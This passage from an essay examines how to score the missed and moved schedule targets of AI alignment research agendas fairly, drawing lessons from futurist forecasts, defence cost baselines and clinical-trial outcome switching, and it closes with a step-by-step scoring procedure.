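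Luu's percentages are more useful for deciding whether to rely on a futurist's exact words, while Karnofsky's are more useful for deciding whether futurists are worth listening to at all. Neither set is neutral. Karnofsky was using the record to defend long-range forecasts about AI. Luu graded alone and left some of Kurzweil's predictions unchecked because Kurzweil's score was already so low.

Luu's scores also make it hard to compare vague authors with specific ones. Luu thought Naisbitt had a better general sense of where the world was heading than almost any of the other futurists, but gave him no comparable percentage. Someone who looked only at the percentages would see 7% for Kurzweil and nothing for Naisbitt, though Kurzweil took the greater risk by being specific.

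### What carries over to research schedules

Kurzweil gave himself 86%, more than twice what the nine volunteers found, which is good reason to distrust self-grading. OpenAI and Anthropic also judged for themselves whether they had met some of their targets. But not everyone inflates their own record. The programmer Steve Yegge, whose technology predictions Luu put at about 50%, thought readers had been too generous to him, and John Wentworth reported his own missed date. It is therefore safer to grade each claim again from its original wording than to cut every self-awarded score in half.

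Scorers should also expect some research claims to be undecidable. If each claim had a 12% chance of being undecidable, as the volunteers' verdicts for 2009 might suggest, an agenda with three independent claims would have a 32% chance of including at least one. The figure for research could be quite different, but scorers will have to guess on any undecidable claim if their scorecard allows only "met" and "missed".

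The futurists' success rates do not carry over to research agendas, because futurists mostly predict events they do not control. Kurzweil had built speech recognition systems himself, but he could not make the public give up typing. Research leaders predict their own work, and can add staff, choose an easier target or stop. Armstrong and Sotala treat a plan as a conditional prediction, so a scorer has to check whether anybody carried it out, which is unnecessary for a prediction about cables.

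Asimov's 44% is therefore a poor guide to how many research goals to expect a team to meet. A team could do much better by setting modest goals, or much worse by dropping good plans for even better ones. Outsiders may also need a company's internal records to check a research claim, whereas they can check a prediction about printers by looking around an office.

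## Moved targets in defence budgets and clinical trials

When an alignment team changes a target, it usually decides how much to say about the old one. US weapons programmes and clinical trials have had the same problem for decades, and in both fields outsiders eventually wrote rules about what must stay on the record.

### How cost growth disappeared

Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act in 1982, after large overruns on weapons such as the Black Hawk helicopter. The act makes the Department of Defense (DOD) tell Congress when a major programme's unit cost grows past set limits. Unit cost is roughly the programme's total cost divided by the number of aircraft or missiles it buys. DOD compares it with a baseline, an approved statement of the programme's cost, schedule and performance goals.

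Before 2006 the limits were 15% and 25% above the latest baseline, and DOD could approve a new baseline when the old goals became unachievable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) that a new baseline "resets the measurement of cost growth to zero". DOD had given the F/A-22 fighter 14 new baselines.

| Programme | Unit cost since latest baseline | Unit cost since first baseline |
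|---|---|---|
| F/A-22 fighter | Down 0.3% in 4 months | Up 72% in 143 months |
| H-1 helicopter upgrades | Down 1% in 20 months | Up 102% in 87 months |
| V-22 aircraft | Up 6% in 20 months | Up 132% in 212 months |
| Javelin anti-tank missile | Up 4% in 34 months | Up 208% in 174 months |

DOD reported the figures in the middle column to Congress but not those in the last column, which exclude inflation. The reported figures were accurate, and GAO agreed that managers need a new baseline when they can no longer meet the old one. But a member of Congress who read only the middle column would have thought the H-1 upgrades were getting slightly cheaper, when their unit cost had doubled.

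### The original baseline comes back

Congress added a second comparison in the defence authorisation act for 2006. A programme now has a "significant" or "critical" breach if it exceeds either of the limits in the relevant row.

| Breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

Suppose DOD plans to buy a missile for $10 million each. After a restructuring it sets a new baseline of $12.5 million, and the cost then reaches $14 million. That is 12% above the current baseline, which is not a breach, but 40% above the original, which is a significant one. At $15 million, the cost would be 20% above the current baseline and 50% above the original, and the breach would be critical.

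The second comparison also catches a programme whose baseline is often reset. If DOD set a new baseline every time the cost had grown by 14%, the programme would never reach the 15% limit, but its cost would be 48% above the original baseline after three rounds and 69% above it after four.

Congress passed a law that changed the starting point for measuring programmes' cost growth. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, the change moved 11 programmes from no breach to a significant breach, even though their costs had not jumped when the law passed.

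DOD can revise the original baseline only after a critical breach. The law then presumes that the programme will end unless the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that it is essential to national security. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* reported that the F-22A (formerly the F/A-22) did not count as a breach under the new rules, even though it had exceeded its original baseline by more than 50%.

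Changing what a programme will deliver is harder to deal with than changing its baseline. In 2002 the unit cost of the Comanche helicopter was 62% above its baseline. DOD had cut the order roughly in half and excluded the effect of that cut, so it reported growth of 18%, which was below the critical limit. GAO objected that Congress could not see most such adjustments.

DOD had a point, though, because a smaller order can make a well-run programme look badly run. When DOD cut its order for one small bomb from 24,000 to 12,600, the price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000. But the fixed development costs were spread over fewer bombs, and the Congressional Research Service says the programme's unit cost rose by 17%, enough for a significant breach. Congress needs both figures and the reason they moved in opposite directions.

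### Late against which date?

The Nunn-McCurdy limits apply only to cost, so a programme can fall years behind without breaching them. A separate rule requires DOD to send Congress an extra quarterly report if a major milestone slips by six months or more (Congressional Research Service, *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, 2025).

GAO reports measure delay both from the first full estimate and from the year before, and the two figures can differ greatly. One annual review found that delivery schedules had slipped by an average of just over a month between 2018 and 2019, but that the programmes were on average more than two years late against their first full estimates.

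GAO also keeps measuring delays when a programme has no valid baseline. The Sentinel nuclear missile programme had a Nunn-McCurdy breach in January 2024, and DOD withdrew the programme's baselines while restructuring it. Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026) reports that GAO still described the first flight as about four years late, with a new date of March 2028.

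Averages are more vulnerable to missing dates. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the expected time from programme start to first usable capability at just over 12 years, but notes that this excludes six programmes with no new delivery date. Most of the six are setting new baselines because of long delays. The 17 unfinished programmes with dates are expected to take 149 months on average. If the missing six took 200 months each, the average for all 23 would be 162 months. The average can therefore improve when a programme is delayed so badly that it no longer has a delivery date.

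Eight other programmes had delayed tests or production decisions in the past year without officially moving their delivery dates by more than a year. GAO treats this as a sign that the final dates are unrealistic, because the remaining work has to fit into less time.

For highly sensitive classified programmes whose costs pass the Nunn-McCurdy limits, Congress has written the comparison of dates into law. A 2024 provision in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires their reports to list each major milestone's date under the original baseline, the current baseline and the current estimate.

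### Outcome switching in clinical trials

A trial of a heart drug might measure deaths, heart attacks, hospital stays and blood pressure. Before the trial begins, the researchers are supposed to record in a public register which outcomes they will measure and which is primary, meaning the main test of the drug. Outcome switching means later dropping or adding outcomes without telling readers.

Switching matters because chance alone will make some results look good. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. If the researchers measure ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Anyone who reads only about the positive outcome will think the drug passed its test.

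In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested how often trial reports in five leading medical journals departed from the planned outcomes without saying so. They compared each new report with the protocol written before the trial or, if they could not find one, with the trial's registry entry. They accepted a new outcome if the report said it was new. Whenever they found undeclared changes, they sent the journal a correction letter and tracked its response.

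Of the 67 trials they checked, 58 needed a letter. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, 354 planned outcomes were missing from the published reports and 357 new ones had appeared without explanation, more than five of each per trial. These totals combine primary outcomes with minor ones, so they don't show how often switching changed a trial's main conclusion.

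The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that lets researchers change their outcomes if they disclose the change and give a reason.

### "The change was justified"

Some editors and researchers replied that COMPare was holding trials to the wrong standard. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued that early register entries are often vague or out of date, and that COMPare ignored legitimate later amendments. In a second *COMPare* paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed the researchers' replies and found that researchers commonly argued that outcomes chosen after a trial had started could still count as chosen in advance.

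Changing a trial's outcome measure partway through can be legitimate. In many trials the researchers don't know which patients are getting the drug until the end. If they change the outcome they measure before they find out, they can't be picking the one that makes the drug look best. New evidence from another trial might also show that the original outcome was a poor measure of patients' health.

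But a reader of the final report can't tell a change of this kind from a dishonest one unless the report says when it happened and why. COMPare objected to undisclosed changes, and a good reason for a change doesn't excuse failing to disclose it. The objection about vague register entries is stronger. If an entry lists only "quality of life", a scorer may record a switch when the researchers simply chose a particular questionnaire. Researchers should therefore write the first entry more carefully, and scorers should be somewhat lenient when it is poor.

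### What the two fields agree on

The rules for defence budgets and clinical trials both allow targets to change, but they require the original to stay on record and each change to be dated and explained, so that readers can compare the results with both the original and the latest version. GAO later confirmed that, after its 2005 report, DOD began to list every new baseline with its approval date and the reason for it. Trial registers keep old versions of their entries, and under CONSORT the published paper should explain any change.

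These rules make the record more accurate, but there is little evidence that they help projects finish on time. Nunn-McCurdy breaches fell from about six a year in 2007–2010 to about two a year in 2011–2015, but the Congressional Research Service found that few analysts credited the act. Tighter budgets and fewer new programmes might explain the fall just as well. By 2026 GAO was still finding that delivery times were getting longer.

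### Does the remedy work for research?

Alignment agendas differ from weapons programmes and clinical trials in two ways. First, the Air Force can specify a finished helicopter fairly exactly, but a team studying how neural networks represent concepts may not know what its result will look like. Second, Congress can cut a programme's budget and journals can refuse to publish an unregistered trial, but hardly anyone has similar power over an AI company's research plans, though a public funder such as ARIA has some over the teams it pays.

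A percentage limit works for the cost of a missile but not for alignment research, because nobody can say whether a theory of abstraction is 30% behind. A date set early in a research agenda also deserves less weight than one set early in a weapons programme. The Pentagon makes a similar allowance, because the legal "original baseline" normally dates from the start of full development, after a phase for maturing the technology. Much alignment research is still in the equivalent of that earlier phase.

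GAO also criticises DOD for fixing its baselines before design begins, because programmes then spend years building to old requirements and risk delivering something obsolete. As with any change of direction, the original plan should stay on record as evidence of what the team expected, but nobody should have to carry it out.

Keeping that evidence does not require a regulator. COMPare had no legal powers, and most of its letters went unpublished, but it could still count the missing outcomes because the protocols and registers were public. Anthropic voluntarily keeps an archive and change log for its safety roadmap. Secrecy is not a complete excuse for withholding the evidence, since even classified weapons programmes have to show their old and new dates to a few members of Congress. An AI company could show its dates to an outside reviewer.

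COMPare's way of counting can also be applied to research agendas. Suppose a team publishes six milestones in 2027 and announces seven results in 2029, only three of them from the list. A scorer would record three planned milestones reported, three missing and four added. If the team explains in its announcement what happened to the missing three, there is nothing to correct, even if they turned out to be a waste of time. If it doesn't, readers will probably think seven results is a better record than three out of six.

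Alignment teams need to explain changes to their targets even more fully than trial teams do. Trial researchers can often change which outcome they measure before they have seen any results, but the leader of a research agenda sees how the work is going every week, so any change could be a response to poor progress. A team that sets a new target should therefore say what it knew at the time about its progress on the old one.

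The lack of an outside authority does the most damage when a team publishes no first version of its plan, or quietly deletes it. Congress can order DOD to produce a baseline, but outsiders can only save copies of what a lab chooses to publish. GAO sensibly leaves the Missile Defense Agency's main system out of its analysis, and says so in the report, because the system has no long-term cost and schedule baselines to measure progress against. An agenda with no dated plan should be treated the same way, because it can't be judged either late or on time.

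## What a fair comparison between agendas requires

Counting missed dates won't show which alignment agendas deliver, because their leaders made different kinds of claims about steps of very different sizes. The table compares the cases using only readings of each claim that were fair when it was made.

| Claim | Type | Hedge | Strictest reading | Most lenient reading | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
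| Wentworth: algorithms by June 2022 | Forecast mixed with hope | "expect/hope" | Missed | Missed | Nothing |
| Wentworth: the field shares a paradigm | Forecast | "~5 years" | Failed | Open into 2027, but almost certain to fail | Whatever grace "~" allows |
| Wentworth: the plan works before AGI | Forecast | "Better than a 50/50 chance" | Open | Open | The whole claim |
| OpenAI: core alignment problem solved by mid-2027 | Company goal | "not guaranteed to succeed" | Failed in May 2024, with the team | Open | The 2027 deadline |
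| Anthropic: interpretability detects most problems by 2027 | Company goal | No figure for "reliably" or "most" | Not met | Arguably met | The later deadline, at the end of 2027 |
| Anthropic: seven roadmap deliverables | Goals, some with stated confidence | "Moderate confidence" to "highly confident" | 1 of 7 on time | 6 of 7 on time | Newer goals |
| Google DeepMind: complete reverse-engineering | Hope | No date | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Nothing |
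| ARIA: the 2024 plan for Safeguarded AI | Plan | Sums and team numbers given as "up to" or "expected" | Two planned phases never happened | Withdrawn for published reasons | The toolkit, due by the end of 2027 |

None of these speakers made a claim that had a date, a numerical probability and an outside judge. Small steps also reached a clear outcome much more often than large ones. For example, Anthropic finished a report on data retention, but nobody knows yet whether Wentworth's plan will work.

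The cases are hard to score for different reasons, such as a deadline set by AGI's arrival, missing compute, vague wording or a change of aim. Counting misses would hide these differences. It would also rank Wentworth near the bottom and Google DeepMind's old hope near the top, only because Wentworth gave dates and the DeepMind team did not.

### Agendas that leave nothing to check

Comparing agendas by their visible misses creates a selection problem, because only agendas that publish dates can visibly miss them. If two agendas each finish half their steps on time, one that published ten dated steps will have five visible misses, while one that published none will have a clean record even though its work went no better.

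The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has no row in the table because it never gave a date for its main research programme of 2017 to 2020. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described an attempt to build new foundations for AI that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to the training methods behind modern neural networks. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, thought it "very possible" that the institute could clear up enough basic confusion before AGI arrived.

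The same post announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it had a particular reason to release them. Soares worried that the work might help others build more capable AI, and said that researchers thought more freely in private. He expected substantial costs, including that donors would find it harder to know whether the research deserved their money.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. This was partly because the work was going too slowly relative to when they thought AGI might arrive. Soares did not know whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

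MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. Bourgon (2024) writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it put policy and communications first in 2023. Technical research continued, but Duleba, who used to work there, says it is now a much smaller part of MIRI's work.

The 2017 programme had no due date, so it was neither late nor on time, and the absence of missed deadlines does not give it a perfect record. But its leaders judged it too slow for the deadline they believed in, which is a more serious admission than missing a milestone. Soares defined "largely failed" as a loss of hope, but he and many others at MIRI still had some faith in the theory, so the idea itself is better described as withdrawn.

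In November 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and MIRI gave up the programme as its main effort 25 months later. His forecast was right if "soon" meant within a year, but not if it meant within three. Outsiders could check little else except MIRI's budget. MIRI had expected to spend $6.4 million to $7.4 million in 2020 and spent slightly above that range, mostly because of the pandemic.

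MIRI deserves credit for admitting failure, because an institute that failed privately and said nothing would look better today. But we can't infer from this how good its research judgment was, because nobody outside MIRI knows what odds it gave the project at the start.

### Choices that can decide the result

Critics and supporters who pick which schedule claims to count will each find evidence for their own view. A scorer can prevent most of this by choosing a fixed set of documents before anyone looks up the outcomes, then counting every schedule claim in them. The way the scorer groups the claims can still affect the result, and MIRI's own older records show how much this matters.

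MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) compares the institute's yearly forecasts of progress for 2015 to 2017 with its own later ratings, both on a scale from 1 to 5. Under the headings MIRI had used until then, 8 of the 15 forecasts (53%) matched the rating exactly. When MIRI merged three of its five research areas into one, 6 of 9 matched (67%). MIRI itself pointed out that the merger hid mistakes in the 2016 forecasts, because some of the merged areas had gone better than expected and others worse. MIRI also excluded research that it didn't expect to publish soon, which would have left out much of the programme that later failed.

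It is often unclear who speaks for an agenda. The 2018 update carried Soares's name, but according to a footnote, various MIRI staff put it together and he endorsed the result. When MIRI asked most of its researchers in late 2023 how many years away AGI was, the median answer was nine and one researcher said 52. One staff member disagreed, in a footnote to Bourgon's post, with giving research a lower priority than policy. A fair rule is to hold an agenda to its official documents and to statements by whoever sets its direction, and to treat other remarks as personal forecasts. Nobody should be held to the podcast blurb from The Bayesian Conspiracy that turned Wentworth's AGI estimate into a timeline for alignment.

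A fair comparison should also account for resources. MIRI spent more than $7 million in 2020, whereas Wentworth works mainly with one other person, so a difference in output may be weak evidence about the quality of their ideas. If promised resources never came, as with the compute OpenAI promised, a missed target should count only against whoever controlled those resources.

A claim can be met before its deadline but can't be missed until the deadline arrives, so counting only settled claims favors young agendas. If a team has ten targets for 2029 and meets three by 2026, this method gives it three successes out of three. It is better to leave out every claim that isn't due yet, including those already met. Anthropic completed its automated red-teaming goal in October 2026, but the goal isn't due until January 2027. Without it, the roadmap's record, judged by first published dates, drops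 from five out of seven to four out of six.

Finally, a fair comparison must account for the questions a team never answers. If these don't affect the score, the easiest way to score well is to make claims only about near-certainties. But counting them as misses would punish people for admitting that they don't know. The scorer can instead use the same ten questions for every agenda and publish the number answered with the score. "Right on two out of two, with eight unanswered" gives readers a much better idea of the record than "100%".

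### Adjusting for difficulty

The difficulty of the targets can reverse a comparison. In an invented example, a cautious team and an ambitious team each have ten milestones. The cautious team promises things like a workshop and a literature review, and the ambitious team promises new research results. Before work starts, an outside forecaster gives a probability for each milestone, and so does each team's leader.

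| | Cautious team | Ambitious team |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones met | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Outsider's probability for each | 95% | 20% |
| Number the outsider expected | 9.5 | 2 |
| Met, compared with expected | 0.5 fewer | 2 more |
| Leader's own probability for each | 99% | 50% |
| Leader's Brier score | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Outsider's Brier score | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The cautious team met 90% of its milestones, and the ambitious team met 40%. The cautious team's leader also has the better Brier score, because near-certain events are easy to forecast. Both comparisons reverse when the teams are measured against the outsider's forecasts. The ambitious team met twice as many milestones as the outsider expected, while the cautious team fell slightly short. The ambitious team's leader also forecast the team's results better than the outsider did (a Brier score of 0.25 against 0.28), while the cautious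 team's leader did slightly worse than the outsider (0.10 against 0.09).

The two comparisons measure different skills, and an excellent team can have a leader who is very bad at forecasting. The first counts how many milestones the team meets beyond the outsider's expectation, which shows how well it delivered. The second compares the leader's Brier score with the outsider's, which shows how well the leader understood the work.

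Ten milestones is still a small sample. A team with a true 20% chance at each, independently, would meet four or more about 12% of the time. The adjustment also depends on how accurate the outsider's estimates are. If the outsider had said 40%, the ambitious team would have done exactly as well as expected. And if the outsider knows the team is excellent and raises the probabilities to match, the team gets no credit for being excellent. To measure difficulty, the scorer should ask how likely an ordinary competent team with the same resources would be to succeed.

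Difficulty is also not a measure of value, since a milestone can be very hard and useless. MIRI partly addressed this in its progress scale by rating each year mainly on its most important results, so one large result counted for more than many small ones.

Outside forecasts exist for a few of the real cases. In 2023 a play-money market gave OpenAI a 15% chance of meeting its four-year goal. Measured against that forecast, a miss would put OpenAI 0.15 of a milestone behind expectations, while success would put it 0.85 ahead. Missing a goal that hardly anyone expected a team to reach should do little damage to the team's reputation.

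### "Only the timing was wrong"

Forecasters often explain away their failed predictions. Philip Tetlock went back to some of the political experts in his study after events had settled their forecasts. Those who had been wrong often said that only their timing was wrong, or that the predicted event had almost happened. Others blamed an unforeseeable shock, or said that theirs had been the right mistake to make. Experts who had been confident and wrong used these defences most, and many of them changed their minds less than their earlier answers required. Experts who had been right seldom volunteered that they had almost been wrong.

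The defences are sometimes fair. If engineers finish a flood barrier two years late and no flood comes in the meantime, the delay does little harm. If the flood comes a year before they finish, the barrier is too late to stop it. Alignment researchers are preparing for dangerous AI, so the timing defence is fair only if dangerous AI also arrives late. Jan Leike allowed for this in advance in OpenAI's case. Anyone who uses the timing defence should also name a new date, and accept that they have missed again if that date passes too.

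"It almost happened" is a fair defence when someone has measured how close the result came. A lie detector that had to catch 90% of lies and caught 89% nearly passed. A team that says it was one insight away from success has no such measurement, and the team behind any unfinished project could say the same. Scorers should also treat narrow passes the same way, recording a detector that catches 90.5% as a narrow success.

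A near miss is rarely a good defense of a very confident forecast. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by 50.6% to 49.4%. Someone who had given independence a 45% chance could reasonably cite that margin in their defense, but someone who had given it 95% could not. A result that close suggests the two outcomes were nearly equally likely, so 95% would have been far too confident even if independence had won.

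Another defence is that a failed project was still a good bet. In the comments on a fundraising post by MIRI (2025), an employee, speaking personally, described a research push around 2020 that came to essentially nothing as "absolutely the right bet". It may have been, because a project with a 10% chance of an enormous success can be well worth trying. But that defence works only if the 10% estimate was recorded beforehand. The employee also thought MIRI's internal odds for its projects were "pretty calibrated", but nobody outside MIRI can check this.

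### Will scoring make researchers timid?

The best argument against scoring is that goals are supposed to make people try harder. A nearly impossible target may get more out of a team than a realistic one, even if the team falls short. If outsiders treat every shortfall as a failure, leaders will choose easy targets or keep quiet, and the public will know less. Soares said in 2018 that MIRI would make faster progress without pressure to justify its intuitions to a wide audience, so scoring may also slow research.

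Some leaders don't use plans as targets. Wentworth wrote in the 2023 version of *The Plan* that he isn't "really optimizing to make the plan happen". He thinks of many plans as possible routes and works on the obstacles they share. Marking him down for each step he skips would misread what he was trying to do.

Much of this objection applies only to bad scoring. A scorer who separates goals from forecasts has no reason to treat an ambitious leader as a poor forecaster. Adjusting scores for difficulty rewards hard targets, so leaders gain nothing by setting trivial milestones to protect their records. Reporting unanswered questions keeps silence from looking like success.

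The objection still has some force because many readers will see only the headline. A donor who hears that a small team "missed four of its six goals" may never learn that the goals were hard. MIRI could risk being candid in 2020 because it had already received about $6.4 million that year and wasn't holding its usual fundraiser. A two-person team waiting for its next grant would take a much bigger risk by writing "largely failed". Funders can reduce that risk by asking for forecasts and promising not to cut support over a single miss. They have good reason to, because a grantee who hides a failing project will keep spending their money on it.

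### Private forecasts, outside judges and bets

A leader can keep an inspiring public goal and record a private forecast. The company might announce that it aims to have a detector by 2029, while its head of research leaves a sealed note with an outsider putting the chance at 25%. The staff don't have to see the pessimistic forecast, and anyone can score it after 2029. Wentworth's eight-year estimate would have been much more useful as evidence if he had lodged it with someone in 2021 instead of revealing it a year later. The outsider has to publish how many notes each person deposits, or people could deposit ten and reveal only the most accurate. Sealed notes don't help a funder or a recruit who has to decide now, so they should ask to see the forecast in confidence.

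Anthropic and OpenAI have judged for themselves whether they met their own targets. Outside judges solve this problem, but good ones are hard to find in a small field because the people who understand a result often work for a competitor or a friend. A less expert judge can still do the job if the group making the claim has written the test carefully.

A public bet can include both a forecast and someone to judge it. *Provably Safe AI*, by Goldhaber and Omohundro, listed projects that might show the value of designing systems with mathematical proofs of safety, which is close to the idea behind Safeguarded AI. One project was a mechanical lock that could be proved impossible to pick. In the comments, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down co-authorship of a major paper on this approach, offered to bet against the lock. Goldhaber put up $1,000 against $10,000.

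Goldhaber and Hatfield-Dodds agreed that Hatfield-Dodds wins their bet at the end of 2026 unless someone has designed a lock with a formal proof that it can't be mechanically picked, and has made at least three copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick one, and they get to study it first. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each of them gives half his stake to charity.

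One reader wanted them to define "pick" in advance. Another replied that a good definition is a large part of what the designers have to achieve, so a trusted person should decide later whether theirs is adequate. They chose an arbiter from the team that runs the LessWrong forum, who said he didn't know the subject well and would probably go with a majority vote of his colleagues.

The stakes also put a lower bound on how likely each man thought he was to win. Leaving aside the charity outcome, Goldhaber breaks even with a 1 in 11 chance of winning, or about 9%, and Hatfield-Dodds with about 91%. Goldhaber could therefore take the bet without expecting the lock to appear. He later revised his forecast in public, more clearly than most research leaders do. He wrote that his probability had fallen below 10% because he had expected a relevant project to start within six months and none had.

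But the bet may not show whether the lock is possible, because Hatfield-Dodds wins this month even if nobody has tried to build one. He had offered to discuss making the bet depend on a registered attempt, which would have tested the idea more directly. A loss for Goldhaber also wouldn't mean that his co-author Steve Omohundro had made a failed prediction. Omohundro declined to bet, writing, "I'm not saying these projects will happen, but rather that they should happen."

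Private forecasts take the least effort of the three remedies and would help most agendas. Outside judges are worth the extra effort when a company bases an announcement on its own measurements. Bets work best when two people disagree sharply about one event, but they are too rare to cover a whole agenda.

### A scoring procedure

Someone comparing two or more agendas could work through these steps.

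1. Choose the agendas, the documents and the period before looking up any outcomes, and collect every schedule claim in them. Note the questions on which an agenda made no claim.
2. Copy each claim word for word with its date and speaker. Record whether it is a forecast, goal, plan or commitment, and any probability or condition.
3. Write down the readings that were fair at the time, and who controlled each condition.
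4. Find an outside forecast from before the outcome. If there isn't one, ask someone who doesn't know the result how likely an ordinary team with those resources was to succeed.
5. Set aside claims that aren't due yet, even if they have already succeeded.
6. Give a verdict on each reading, against both the first and the latest version of the target. Score any change of aim as a separate decision.
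7. Have a second person repeat steps 3 and 6 independently, and publish the disagreements, since Kurzweil's graders show how large they can be.
8. Report how many milestones each agenda met and how many the outside forecaster expected, together with the unanswered questions. Give Brier scores only to forecasts with probabilities.
9. Rank the agendas only if the order stays the same on every fair reading and the gap is too large to be luck.
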